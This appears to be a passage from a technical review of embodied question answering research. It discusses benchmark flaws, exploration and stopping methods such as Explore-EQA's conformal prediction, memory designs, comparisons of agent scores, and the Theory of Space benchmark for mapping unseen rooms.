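In the closed-loop condition, the model chose every move itself. It never produced an invalid action, but it never succeeded, which required getting within 1.5 metres of the target with the target in view. It took 12 actions on average and travelled 1.03 metres, whereas the reference routes averaged 6.6 metres within a single room and 22.9 metres through four or more. The researchers conclude that the evidence was available along the route but the agent failed to gather it.

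MomaGraph-R1, a model trained to describe scenes as graphs of objects and their relations, also reached no targets. It could answer only if it declared that it had arrived. It gave usable answers to 128 of the 800 questions and got 54 right, which is 42.2% of the questions it answered and 6.8% of the whole set. Reporting only the first figure would make a failed run look similar to the blind model.

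### Flaws that the audit found in its own questions

The near-tie between 45.4% and 45.5% looks like proof that the agent's images made no difference. The scores by type of question show that this isn't so:

| Type of question | Number | No images | Closed loop | Oracle replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence across rooms | 131 | 61.1% | 61.1% | 69.5% |
| Count over the whole route | 120 | 33.3% | 27.5% | 30.5% |
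| Number of rooms visited | 116 | 28.4% | 32.8% | 68.1% |
| Whether something was there | 113 | 57.5% | 40.7% | 71.4% |
| Whether something seen later left the view | 102 | 36.3% | 61.8% | 39.6% |
| Which room held something | 80 | 65.0% | 46.3% | 65.4% |
| Which of two things came first | 73 | 43.8% | 57.5% | 73.2% |
| Counting | 65 | 36.9% | 38.5% | 46.2% |

The agent's images lowered its score by 17 points on questions about whether something was there and raised it by 25 points on questions about whether something left the view. The images changed many answers, but about as often for the worse as for the better, so these differences happen to cancel out.

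Garg and colleagues examined these types one by one and found several faults. Four types, with 397 questions in total, are largely answerable from text. The clearest case is questions about the order in which two things came into view. A model that saw only the options "Before" and "After", without the question, picked the right one 60.3% of the time. The blind model scored 65.0% on questions about which room held something, perhaps partly because its prompt named the target's room. But the model sometimes mistook that name for the robot's location and declined to answer about any other room.

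Questions about things leaving the view have a different fault. One example from the training set asks whether a bed was visible and later gone. The bed appears only in the first two of the route's seven images, so the correct answer is "yes". But the program stored as evidence only the first and last images in which the bed is visible. A model that sees those two images sees a bed both times and has good reason to answer "no". This explains why the model did worse with the stored evidence (39.6%) than with the options alone (49.0%). The closed-loop agent began at the same spot as the reference route and may have seen some objects leave its view when it turned round.

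The questions about rooms visited have the opposite fault. The program tended to store one image per room, and the number of images matched the correct answer in 69 of 116 questions. A rule that counted the images without looking at them would therefore score 59.5%, compared with 39.7% for always giving the most common answer. The model scored 67.2% with the stored images and 68.1% with oracle replay, about eight points above the counting rule, but the researchers warn that this difference doesn't measure how much the model gained from looking at the images.

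In the published counts, four images always meant four rooms, one image always meant two, and three images meant four rooms more often than three. A rule that used these patterns would get 81 of the 116 questions right (69.8%) without opening an image, which is more than the model scored with the images. The rule has an unfair advantage because it comes from the test answers, but it shows that the model's score on these questions is no evidence that it used what was in the images.

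Leaving out these two faulty question types shows how much they affect the main result. The scores for the other six types imply about 50% for the blind model, 45% for the closed-loop agent and 59% for oracle replay. The gap between the closed-loop agent and oracle replay grows slightly, from 12 points to 14. The blind model and the closed-loop agent are no longer nearly tied, because on these questions the agent did worse with its own images than with none.

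To fix these problems, the researchers propose including the image in which the object is missing, giving every question the same number of images, and running one version with blank images and another without the room label.

### How far the audit's result extends

The audit shows that an agent can have a high accuracy score even when its search has failed completely. In a pilot run, the agent took eight actions, moved zero metres and answered both of its questions correctly, including whether a toilet was visible in the kitchen. In another run, the agent walked 10.75 metres to the target and gave the same answers.

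This agent had little chance of succeeding, so the result doesn't show that capable agents fail to search. At each step it saw one image and the name of the target, with no record of its earlier actions or views. It always chose its most probable action, so it would make the same move whenever it saw the same view. Such an agent can alternate between turning left and turning right until the run ends.

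The stopping rule further limited what the agents saw. The simulator ended a run after eight consecutive steps without a change of position, even if the agent was turning on the spot. Looking all the way round in 45-degree turns takes eight steps. The rule ended 172 of the 200 runs, and the median run had only nine actions, so it cut off many agents while they were still looking around. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the results reflect both the model and its set-up.

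*EmbodiedBrain* suggests that the model and set-up both matter a great deal. It tested models on household tasks in houses from ProcTHOR, the generator that the audit also used. With a plain set-up that gave models their recent history, GPT-6.1-Sol completed 57.5% of the tasks and Qwen3.5-9B completed none. When the researchers added maps and a memory, and let the models move by pointing to a place on an overhead view, Qwen3.5-9B completed 34.7%. The mid-sized Qwen3.8-27B completed 64.6% with all these additions, but only 22.8% when it had to move with separate commands such as "forward" and "turn left", as the audit's agent did. In scans of real homes, Qwen3.8-27B found the requested object in 81.1% of episodes. These tests show that stronger agents can search, but none of them measures whether an answer depended on the search.

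The audit's scores also mix two kinds of question. Some are about the house, such as which room holds the kettle, and have the same answer whatever path the agent takes. Others are about a particular run, such as how many rooms the robot entered, and the answer scored as correct describes a reference route that the agent didn't follow. An agent that stayed in one room and said so would be marked wrong. Garg and colleagues keep these questions because they say the score is what a deployed system would produce. But someone who asked a deployed robot how many rooms it had entered would want to know about its own run. For these questions, the gap between the closed-loop run and the replay doesn't measure a failure to gather evidence.

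Oracle replay is also an imperfect upper limit. It supplies the right route and selects the relevant images for each question, so part of its lead over the closed-loop run comes from the selection. But even with this help, the model answered only 57.4% of questions correctly, although the simulator's log contains every answer. Some logged objects fill as few as 33 pixels of the image. A model that interprets images better would probably gain more from the evidence, so the 12-point gap may understate how much a failed search lowers accuracy.

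The audit separates finding evidence from answering with it, but it can't show whether a model uses a memory it has been given. *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?* (2026) tests that directly, on a benchmark with 800 test answers. The models had two records of what the agent had seen, one in text and one as a graph of objects and their relations. Swapping the graph for a different one changed 12 of the 800 answers, while rerunning the test with no swap changed between 9 and 12. Swapping the text lowered accuracy by 16.4 points. The models made little or no use of the graph, which their accuracy alone would not have revealed.

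## How do agents decide where to look and when to stop?

A searching agent must repeatedly choose between going somewhere new and stopping to answer. It can base that choice on a map of where it has been, its memory of what it has seen, and the question. The simplest exploration method uses only the map.

### Frontier exploration

Brian Yamauchi proposed frontier exploration for robots in 1997, and most EQA agents still build on it. Ren and colleagues describe a typical version in the paper that introduced Explore-EQA. The agent's depth camera measures the distance to every visible surface. A program uses these measurements to fill in a 3D grid of small cubes, marks each cube as free, occupied or not yet seen, and flattens the grid into a floor map. Frontiers are the places on this map where explored free space meets unexplored space. The agent picks a frontier, moves up to 3 metres towards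 it, faces the unexplored side, takes a new picture and updates the map.

The program marks space as explored only if it appeared in the lower half of the image and the middle half of its width, an area that mostly shows what is close to the camera. A bedroom that the agent saw only from a distance, through a doorway, therefore stays on the list of places to visit.

Ren and colleagues set the agent's step limit at three times the square root of the floor area in square metres, which is 30 steps for 100 square metres and 60 for 400. Many later papers report the fraction of this limit that an agent used.

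An agent that uses plain frontier exploration will eventually cover the building, but when asked about the stove, it is no more likely to head for the kitchen than for the bathroom.

### How Explore-EQA uses the question

Explore-EQA keeps the map and the frontiers but lets the question influence which frontier comes next. It uses Prismatic, an open VLM whose answer probabilities the researchers could read. At each stop, the agent works as follows:

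1. A program picks three well-separated spots of free floor in the current image and writes the letters A, B and C on them.
2. The VLM gets this image and the question, and has to choose which letter to explore. Its probability for each letter is the local value of that spot.
3. The VLM then has to say whether any direction in the image is worth exploring. Its probability of answering "yes" is the global value of the whole view.
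4. The program combines the two values into one rating for each spot and writes it onto the map, blurring it over the floor nearby.
5. The program draws the next frontier at random. A frontier's chance rises with the rating at the frontier itself and with the average rating of the space up to 3 metres beyond it.

The rating of a spot $p$ is

$$\text{SV}_p = \exp(\tau_L \cdot \text{LSV}_p + \tau_G \cdot \text{GSV}_p)$$

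where LSV is the local value, GSV is the global value, and the two multipliers $\tau$ set how strongly the ratings steer the search. The global value is necessary because the local values always add up to 1, even when the camera faces nothing useful. Suppose that a doorway in one image and a bare corner in another both have a local value of 0.6, but the global values of the two images are 0.9 and 0.1. With both multipliers at 3, the doorway's rating is $e^{4.5} \approx 90$ and the corner's is $e^{2.1} \approx 8$.

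With neither value, the agent did no better than plain frontier exploration. Without the global value, it did well early on but then got stuck in places that had looked good in a single view. Raising the multipliers too far had a similar effect, because the VLM sometimes rated the wrong region higher and the agent kept following those ratings.

Ren and colleagues also tried guiding the search with CLIP, an older model that scores how well an image matches a text. In one example, the question was whether a gray bedroom curtain was down. The agent was in a living room with a door to the bedroom. CLIP's scores highlighted the sofa, while the VLM chose the door.

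On the 500 HM-EQA questions, Explore-EQA needed fewer steps than plain frontier exploration to reach the same accuracy. The difference was clearest when the agents had used 20% to 30% of their allowed steps. Even with all its allowed steps, Explore-EQA answered only about 60% of the questions correctly, largely because the VLM misread objects that the agent had found. Training the VLM on 300 of the questions raised its accuracy on the other 200 from 56.2% to 68.1%, without changing the search method.

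### When to stop

Ren and colleagues tested having the agent stop when the VLM was confident, as measured by the entropy of its answer probabilities, which is low when one answer dominates. This worked badly because the VLM often gave a confident answer while the agent was facing an empty wall. They also tried asking the VLM whether it could answer from the current view, and stopping when its probability of "yes" was high enough. With this relevance score, the agent tended to search for too long.

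Their solution uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. The agent starts with all the answer options and crosses some off at each step. When only one is left, it stops and gives that answer. The score of option $y$ at step $t$ is

$$\rho_y^t = \text{Rel}(x^t)\,\big(\hat f_y(x^t) - 1\big)$$

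where $\text{Rel}(x^t)$ is the relevance score of the current view and $\hat f_y(x^t)$ is the VLM's probability for the option. The score lies between −1 and 0. It falls far below 0 only when the view is relevant and the VLM thinks the option unlikely. Ren and colleagues describe a high score as a sign of both confidence and relevance, but by their formula an irrelevant view also gives every option a high score. This is useful, because an empty wall then rules nothing out.

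The agent rules out an option when its score falls below a threshold set from practice runs with known answers. For each practice run $i$, the researchers subtract the correct answer's lowest score across all steps from 1 to get $\kappa_i$. With $N$ practice runs and a permitted failure rate of $\epsilon$, they sort these numbers from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, which they call $\hat q$. The threshold is $1-\hat q$.

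For example, with 300 practice runs and $\epsilon = 0.2$, $\hat q$ is the 241st number. If $\hat q$ is 1.6, the threshold is −0.6, so the correct answer's score stayed at or above −0.6 throughout 241 of the 300 runs.

Suppose the question is "Where did I leave the black suitcase?" and the agent takes three steps. Each cell below shows the VLM's probability for an option, followed by the option's score. The numbers are invented.

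| View | Relevance | A: bedroom | B: living room | C: storage room | D: dining room | Options left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A hallway wall | 0.1 | 0.70, −0.03 | 0.10, −0.09 | 0.10, −0.09 | 0.10, −0.09 | A, B, C, D |
| 2. A bedroom with no suitcase | 0.7 | 0.05, −0.67 | 0.35, −0.46 | 0.40, −0.42 | 0.20, −0.56 | B, C, D |
| 3. A suitcase in a storage room | 0.9 | 0.02, −0.88 | 0.08, −0.83 | 0.85, −0.14 | 0.05, −0.86 | C |

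At the first step, the VLM assigns 70% confidence to the bedroom, and a rule based on confidence might stop there. The conformal rule keeps all four options because the view is irrelevant. It eliminates the bedroom after the second view and leaves only the storage room after the third. If several options remain when the agent runs out of steps, or if none do, the agent gives the answer the VLM rated most likely from the most relevant view.

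The threshold comes from the lowest score in each practice run, so the guarantee covers the whole search, not just one step. The correct answer is kept to the end with at least 80% probability if the new houses and questions come from the same distribution as the practice ones and the agent explores in the same way.

That 80% is an average over all runs, including those in which several options remain. If only 40% of runs narrowed to a single answer, half of those answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Ren and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.5 in their tests with a real robot, which guarantees very little.

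Conformal prediction saves time. To answer 58% of the simulated questions correctly, the agent needed about 71% of its step allowance with this method and 85% with the relevance score alone.

Conformal stopping needs the VLM's probabilities, which Ren and colleagues could not get from GPT-4V. Agents built on such models often just ask the model whether they have seen enough. Zhang, Savaliya and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o in *FAST-EQA* and found that its responses varied between runs, which sometimes made their agent stop too early.

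### Remembering what the agent saw

Explore-EQA's map stores ratings for one question but doesn't record what is in each room. An agent must store more than that to compare bedsheets in two different rooms. Two earlier systems show the main alternatives.

3D-Mem, by Yang and colleagues, keeps a selection of the images the agent has taken. At each step, a VLM uses these images and the available frontiers to choose where to go. GraphEQA, built by Saxena and colleagues in 2024, maintains a scene graph, whose nodes are objects and rooms and whose links are relations such as "on" or "in". The graph grows as the agent moves, and the agent also keeps images relevant to the current question.

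A graph is compact and easy to search, but its designer has to decide what to record before any question arrives. If the graph lists a mug on the counter but not the picture on the mug, the agent can't recover the picture from the graph. Images keep such details, but they accumulate as the agent explores, and an image alone doesn't give a route back to the place it shows.

Published scores don't show which design is better. On HM-EQA, GraphEQA scored 63.5% and 3D-Mem 50.4%. On OpenEQA's active questions, 3D-Mem scored above 50. GraphEQA scored 30.1 on them when other researchers ran it, below the 35.5 GPT-4 scored without images. These agents also differ in how they move, how they stop and which models they use.

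Newer systems combine the two designs. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *ObsGraph*, organise images into three layers: rooms, views of those rooms, and close-up crops of objects. To answer a question, a language model picks out relevant rooms, then relevant views within them, then objects. What it finds determines what the agent can do next. For the question "Is the stove off?", the possibilities are roughly these:

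- If the memory has a view of the stove from across the room, the agent can go back for a closer view or a different angle.
- If it has a kitchen but no stove, the agent can explore the rest of the kitchen, provided that it is there.
- If it has neither, the agent heads for a frontier.

In ObsGraph, the agent uses the question to decide what to retrieve but not what to store, so the same memory can serve the next question. Lee and colleagues argue that GraphEQA's selection of images is less suitable when the task changes. The difference matters in tests like Cai and colleagues' adaptation of OpenEQA, in which an agent answers several questions in the same building and carries its memory from one to the next.

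FAST-EQA keeps only a few images for each object in the question, so its memory stays small however long the search. Zhang and colleagues timed it at 2.5 seconds per step, compared with 4.9 for Explore-EQA and 14.5 for 3D-Mem. These times include calls to large models, so memory design accounts for only part of the difference.

In *SuperNav-1.5* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent decides what is worth remembering. It pins notes to a floor map, each with a name, a description, some facts and a position. To return to a place, the agent selects its note, and a route-planning program finds the path. A small captioning model describes areas that the agent passed but didn't visit.

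Guo and colleagues tested whether these notes help on a second visit. In each of 150 episodes, the agent had to find the same object as before from a different starting place. It succeeded in 82% of episodes with its old notes and 78% without them, and its SPL (success weighted by path length) rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with the notes. These gains are small for an agent that had already searched the house for that object. This is hard partly because the agent must first work out where it is on its old map. In a test of 40 tasks, disabling this step cut success from 82.5% to 72.5%.

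The agent in *EmbodiedBrain* also manages its own memory by saving and deleting images and marking places on an overhead map. Removing the saved images lowered its accuracy on HM-EQA from 77.6% to 73.8%.

### Better ways to choose a frontier

FAST-EQA searches an unfamiliar house as a person would, by going through doors and hallways to the rooms that are likely to matter. A language model first lists those rooms, such as the bedroom and living room for "Where did I leave my blanket?" The agent then treats narrow openings as its frontiers, which a program finds by looking for free spots on the map with obstacles close by on either side. When a VLM recognises one of the listed rooms, the agent goes in, turns full circle and checks whether it can answer.

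Zhang and colleagues removed parts of FAST-EQA one at a time and re-ran it on 100 HM-EQA questions. Accuracy fell most, from 76% to 67%, when they replaced the doorways with ordinary frontiers. But the program ranks doorways by their size and closeness to unexplored space, not by the question. So this gain of only nine questions came from information about how buildings are laid out, not about what to look for.

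When a VLM picks the frontier, the agent can go back and forth between options. 3D-Mem chooses again at every step, even if it hasn't reached the frontier it last chose. If two frontiers look about equally promising, the agent can start towards one, prefer the other after its view changes, and turn back. *Prune-Then-Plan* measures this with the oscillation rate, the share of steps at which the agent is still choosing among the same set of frontiers. For 3D-Mem on EXPRESS-Bench, the rate was 42%.

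*Prune-Then-Plan* uses the VLM only to reject frontiers that look unhelpful, instead of having it pick the best one, and the agent goes to the nearest frontier left. The researchers set the cut-off for rejection using about 5,500 frontiers that people had labelled as good or bad. The oscillation rate fell to 28%.

This helped mainly in long searches. When the answer was less than 5 metres away, the new agent's efficiency score was about the same as 3D-Mem's (48.9 against 49.2), and between 5 and 10 metres it was slightly lower (52.8 against 54.0). Between 10 and 20 metres, it was higher (52.6 against 46.5). These figures leave out questions on which both agents scored zero, so the longer-distance comparison is based on only 96 questions.

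MetaNav, from Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Wandering*, addresses the same problem with a formula. It scores each frontier $f$ as

$$U(f) = \alpha\, s(f) - \beta\, c(f) - \gamma\, p(f)$$

where $s$ is the VLM's rating of the frontier's relevance, $c$ is its distance, and $p$ is a penalty for being close to where the agent has recently been. The penalty adds up a contribution from every earlier position, which shrinks with distance from the frontier and with the time since the agent was there. The agent then commits to the winning frontier for three steps before choosing again.

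If several steps in a row reveal little new space, MetaNav has a language model review its recent moves and write advice on what to avoid and what to try. This advice goes into the VLM's next prompt. Lyu and colleagues tested these parts on GOAT-Bench, where an agent looks for a series of objects. The full agent found 71.4% of them, compared with 66.3% without the review and 64.9% when the VLM alone chose the frontier.

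### Scores on OpenEQA's active questions

MetaNav scored 58.3 for correctness and 45.5 for efficiency on OpenEQA's active form, but the HIMM agent of Li, Wang and colleagues, also from 2026, scored higher on both measures. Both agents use GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

| Agent | Underlying model | Questions | Correctness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain frontier exploration (OpenEQA's first test) | GPT-4V | 184 | 41.8 | 7.5 |
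| Explore-EQA, run by other researchers | GPT-4o | 184 | 46.9 | 23.4 |
| FAST-EQA | GPT-4o, with smaller models for the search | 184 | 49.0 | 27.7 |
| 3D-Mem | GPT-4o | 184 | 52.6 | 42.0 |
| 3D-Mem | GPT-4o | 557 | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| MetaNav | GPT-4o | Compared with 184-question scores | 58.3 | 45.5 |
| HIMM | GPT-4o | Baseline scores match neither 3D-Mem row | 65.6 | 48.7 |
| People, who watched recorded tours | – | All recorded questions about these homes | 85.1 | – |

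HIMM is 19.5 points below people and MetaNav is 26.8 below, although the people did not have to search.

Small differences between rows mean little, because many of the scores come from the same 184 questions and have a standard error of about three points. Zhang and colleagues, unusually, ran their agent three times, and its correctness varied by 1.7 points either way.

Researchers also list results from different question sets side by side. Zhang and colleagues mark which scores in their table are for the full set, including 36.8 for Zhai and colleagues' agent, but such notes can easily be left off leaderboards.

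Studies also differ in the scoring model and in the information the agent has. *Plan in Sandbox, Navigate in Open Worlds* (2026) uses all 557 questions but has a Qwen model judge the answers. The agent in *Hierarchical Floorplan-Guided Vision-Language Exploration for Embodied Question Answering* (2026) beats earlier ones, but it starts with a floor plan, which removes part of the difficulty.

An agent's balance between accuracy and speed can depend on an instruction. *ASENA* (2026) configures its agent for HM-EQA in two ways, once with no request to save steps and once with a target of 30% of the usual step allowance.

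The strongest agents from the autumn of 2026 don't appear in the table, because their developers tested them on other questions. Guo and colleagues used 150 EQA tasks set in a simulator called Habitat-GS and ran five systems on them with the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| SuperNav-1.5 | 87.3% |
| SuperNav, its predecessor | 81.3% |
| FAST-EQA | 55.3% |
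| 3D-Mem | 32.7% |
| GraphEQA | 28.0% |

A 59-point range with one model shows that the set-up around a model makes a very large difference. It is weaker evidence about the individual systems, because the older ones were designed for other simulators and models and may have performed worse when adapted. SuperNav-1.5 leads SuperNav by nine questions. Guo and colleagues also report no blind baseline, so some of the 87.3% may come from guessing.

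Search is still a common cause of failure for these newer agents. *EmbodiedBrain* examined 160 failed attempts, 40 each from question answering, object search, route following and household tasks. In 38.8% of them, the agent settled on the wrong object or place. In another 35.6%, it understood the goal but searched or planned badly.

### What the question adds to the search

Measuring the value of goal-directed search requires keeping the model fixed and changing only how the agent moves. *Prune-Then-Plan* does this on EXPRESS-Bench, using scores that count only answers supported by what the agent saw. An agent that always went to the nearest frontier scored 36.9. The score was 37.8 when the VLM chose the frontier with the question in mind, and 39.5 when the VLM only rejected bad frontiers. In the earlier comparison on EXPRESS-Bench, Fine-EQA scored two points higher than plain frontier exploration.

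These gains are small, but about 80% of EXPRESS-Bench questions have their answer within 10 metres of the start, where almost any exploration method will find it.

Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Foundation Models into Physical-World Agents Pushes the Frontier of Long-Horizon Navigation*, found a larger effect on HM-EQA. In their system, called NavMCP, a VLM decides what evidence it needs and issues requests such as "search the kitchen counters for a coffee maker". A second model, trained for navigation, carries them out. The researchers kept the VLM, Qwen3.5-397B, and replaced the navigator with simpler programs:

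| How the agent moved | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Not at all, answering from the first view | 38.2% |
| Not at all, answering from one panorama | 58.4% |
| Random walk | 60.9% |
| Frontier exploration | 65.3% |
| Navigation model following the VLM's requests | 74.0% |

Following the requests scored 8.7 points higher than frontier exploration. But an agent that only looked around once at the start scored 58.4%, so much of the score on this benchmark doesn't depend on searching. When Lei and colleagues ran Explore-EQA with the same VLM, it scored 57.6%, no better than the single panorama.

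The gain from directed movement was much larger over long distances. Lei and colleagues put NavMCP on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and gave it 60 search tasks in real buildings, 20 in each of three categories. With the navigation model, the robot succeeded in 90% of tasks within one room, 85% of tasks across rooms and 60% of tasks longer than 20 metres. With frontier exploration, the figures were 70%, 60% and 15%. Some of the difference is probably because the navigation model was trained to move through real rooms with imperfect sensors and the frontier program was not.

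In all these comparisons, the agent that ignored the question when choosing its route still used it to decide when it had seen enough. In Lei and colleagues' system, the agent also used the question to decide which observations to write down. The experiments therefore measure the effect of using the question to choose a route, not how well an agent would answer if it had explored the building before anyone asked.

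## How well do models learn a place they explore without a question?

An agent that explores before anyone asks it a question has to learn the whole building, because it doesn't know what will matter later. *Theory of Space* measures how well models do this. A team from Northwestern University, Stanford, the University of Washington and Cornell presented the benchmark at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, partly as an alternative to goal-directed tests, which they criticise. The name plays on "theory of mind", psychologists' term for the ability to model what other people believe. The team defines theory of space as the ability to build, revise and use a mental model of a place that is mostly out of sight.

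The main result is that models answered questions about a place less well after exploring it themselves than after reading a simple program's record of exploring it. With images, the difference was 11 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and three points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

### Twelve objects in three rooms

Each computer-generated layout has three connected rooms, each six by six grid squares, with four household objects per room. The agent starts at a random position. It knows the number of rooms and the names of all 12 objects, but not where any of them is. It can go to an object in view, turn 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or observe a 90-degree field of view. It can also take an extra penalty to learn an object's exact coordinates, but the models rarely did. Exploration ends when the agent decides to stop or after 20 steps, and the questions begin afterward.

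Each layout has a text version and an image version. In the text version, an observation reads like "chair is front-left and near", where "near" means within two grid units. In the image version, the agent gets a picture 384 pixels square and has to judge directions and distances itself. Two reference pictures show it what various distances look like and which side of each object is the front. A model that does well only in the text version can reason about space but has trouble perceiving it in images.

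Five of the nine question types concern routes, such as what someone would see after a given series of moves, and four concern the layout seen from above, such as the coordinates of every object. With three questions of each type for 100 layouts, a model answers 2,700 questions in each setting, none of them multiple choice. An answer with a direction and a distance earns half a mark for each, and coordinates earn partial credit for being close. A program scattered the objects, so common sense about homes, which raised the blind scores on OpenEQA, should help very little.

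### Measuring what the agent could have learned

The researchers wanted to score the exploration itself, apart from the answers. For the text version, they used a measure of information gain:

$$\text{information gain} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\log_2 C_1}{\log_2 M} + \dots + \frac{\log_2 C_N}{\log_2 M}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of objects and $M$ is the number of positions each object could have at the start. $C_i$ is the number of positions for object $i$ still consistent with the agent's observations. The score is 0 when the agent has learned nothing and 1 when its observations leave one possible position for every object.

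Suppose a lamp and a chair each have 64 possible positions. Since $\log_2 64 = 6$, locating each one would take six yes-or-no questions, for a total of 12. By exploring, the agent narrows the lamp to one position ($\log_2 1 = 0$) and the chair to eight ($\log_2 8 = 3$). Locating both would now take three questions instead of 12, so the score is $1 - 3/12 = 0.75$.

The logarithm gives every halving of the possible positions the same weight, whether from 64 to 32 or from two to one, so agents that know very different things can get the same score. An agent that has located the lamp exactly and knows nothing about the chair scores 0.5, and so does an agent that has narrowed each object to eight positions.

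The benchmark's map is 20 by 20, so each object starts with 400 possible squares. To count the squares that remain, the researchers use a standard algorithm called AC-3, which keeps a list of possible squares for each object. It deletes any square that conflicts with every remaining square of some related object, and repeats this until no more can be deleted. It never deletes the true position, but it may keep a few squares that a more thorough search would rule out, so the score can slightly understate what the agent's observations imply.

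The score measures what a perfect reasoner could conclude from the agent's observations, which may be much more than the agent concluded. In the text version, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gathered more information than GPT-5.2 over a whole run but scored lower on the questions (65.9 against 72.0). In the image version, where a picture leaves less doubt about an object's position, the researchers simply measure how much of the layout the agent has covered.

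### Exploring compared with reading a record

To separate failures to find evidence from failures to use it, the researchers wrote rule-based programs to do the exploring, then gave the models the programs' observations to read.

Scout, the program for the image version, turns full circle in each room until it has seen them all. The text version uses terms such as "near" and "front-left", which leave a lot of doubt about where objects are, so the researchers used a more elaborate program called Strategist. After looking round a room, Strategist picks the object whose position is least certain and goes to the spot that would narrow that position down most. It moves on when it has located everything in the room.

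The table gives average scores over the nine types of question. InternVL-3.5 accepts too few images for the image version.

| | Images: scripted record | Images: own exploration | Steps | Text: scripted record | Text: own exploration | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 46.0 | 17.2 | 90.4 | 72.0 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.5 | 57.3 | 13.6 | 86.5 | 81.5 | 13.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.1 | 29.6 | 19.6 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
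| Qwen3-VL | 24.9 | 21.3 | 16.3 | 45.6 | 36.8 | 14.1 |
| InternVL-3.5 | – | – | – | 37.4 | 30.6 | 15.0 |
| GLM-4.6V | 16.7 | 14.4 | 15.0 | 23.4 | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 9.8 | – | 86.7 | 10.8 |

Every model did worse on its own exploration in both versions. With images, the models took about 14 steps or more, while Scout needed about nine.

GPT-5.2's 18-point gap in text makes its exploration look worse than it was, because Strategist searches thoroughly to locate every object. The researchers also gave the models a shorter text record from Scout, a program that only turns round and walks through doors. With Scout's nine steps, GPT-5.2 scored 83.9, about 12 points higher than with its own 11 steps. Gemini scored 86.7, five points higher than with its own exploration.

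The researchers read through the runs to see what went wrong. GPT-5.2 tended to head for any door as soon as it saw one, often before it had finished looking round the room. Its information gain rose quickly and then levelled off, and it often stopped exploring too soon. Gemini usually turned full circle before moving on, much like Scout. The researchers found no clear pattern in Claude's exploration.

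The scores by type of question show what an unfinished search does to the answers. These are GPT-5.2's results with images:

| What the model has to work out | Scripted record | Own exploration | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance from one object to another | 47.3 | 40.0 | 94.5 |
| Where an object would appear to someone at another object, facing the way it faces | 35.0 | 36.7 | 100 |
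| Which object someone is standing at, given their view | 63.9 | 56.2 | 100 |
| Where an object would appear after a series of moves | 54.5 | 43.8 | 100 |
| Which moves lead to a given view | 49.3 | 40.3 | 93.4 |
| The coordinates of all the objects | 64.8 | 43.4 | 93.4 |
| The order in which objects would pass in front of someone turning on the spot | 83.3 | 59.7 | 100 |
| Where an object would appear from given coordinates | 50.3 | 56.9 | 100 |
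| The coordinates of the spot that has a given view | 65.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |

GPT-5.2 lost more than 20 points on listing all the coordinates and on giving the order of objects during a turn. Both tasks involve several objects, so leaving one corner unexplored can make the answer wrong. It lost nothing on a type of question that depends on which way an object is facing, because it could rarely tell and did badly either way.

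The last two scores for its own exploration were probably swapped. In tests with two and four rooms, GPT-5.2 scored about 15 points higher on the last type than on the one above it, and Gemini's scores show the same reversal. This doesn't affect the average.

According to the researchers, the gap between the scripted record and the model's own exploration grows with the number of rooms. Their scores support this in three cases out of four:

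| Points lost by exploring | Two rooms | Three rooms | Four rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, text | 14.5 | 18.4 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.2, images | 7.8 | 11.1 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, images | 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 6.1 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

Even the largest of these gaps is smaller than the gap between models and people in the image version. Three people explored five layouts in each version. With images they scored 96.4, 39 points above Gemini, and took fewer steps. They scored 99.0 when given instruments such as protractors. Chance can't explain a difference that large, even with a sample of only three people.

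In the text version, the people scored only five points higher than Gemini, and GPT-5.2 outscored them when it had Strategist's record. In the image version, most of the gap between these models and people remains when a program does the exploring, so poor exploration accounts for a small part of it.

### Asking a model for its map

Answers alone don't show what a model believes about a place, so the researchers prompted the model to write out its cognitive map at each step of the exploration. A cognitive map represents where things are relative to one another, regardless of where the viewer stands. The model lists every object it has seen so far, giving the direction each one faces and its coordinates relative to the model's starting point. It also writes a local map of the objects now in view, measured from where it currently stands. If an object is right on the local map but wrong on the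 full map, the model saw it correctly and made its mistake later.

The score for the final map is the average of three parts. One is the share of objects that face the right way, and another is the share of pairs of objects whose relative direction is right. The third is a score for position:

$$\text{position score} = \frac{K}{N}\, e^{-\text{RMSE}/L}$$

$K$ is the number of objects on the model's map and $N$ is the number in the scene. RMSE, the root-mean-square error, is the typical distance between an object's position on the map and its true position, and $L$ is the typical distance of the objects from the map's origin. A model that maps nine of the 12 objects with an RMSE one fifth of $L$ scores $0.75 \times e^{-0.2} \approx 0.61$.

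| | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of newly seen objects | 72.4 | 68.5 | 86.8 | 88.2 |
| Facing of newly seen objects | 33.5 | 43.8 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Position no worse than one step earlier | 56.4 | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| Position on the final map | 42.0 | 62.5 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Facing on the final map | 20.2 | 32.2 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
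| Final map overall | 32.2 | 52.1 | 80.0 | 81.4 |

The third row is evidence that models overwrite correct entries. At every step, the researchers checked whether the map placed each object the model had already seen at least as accurately as one step before. With images, GPT-5.2 passed 56.4% of these checks. In the rest, it had made the object's position less accurate, even when the object was no longer in view and the model had no new reason to move it.

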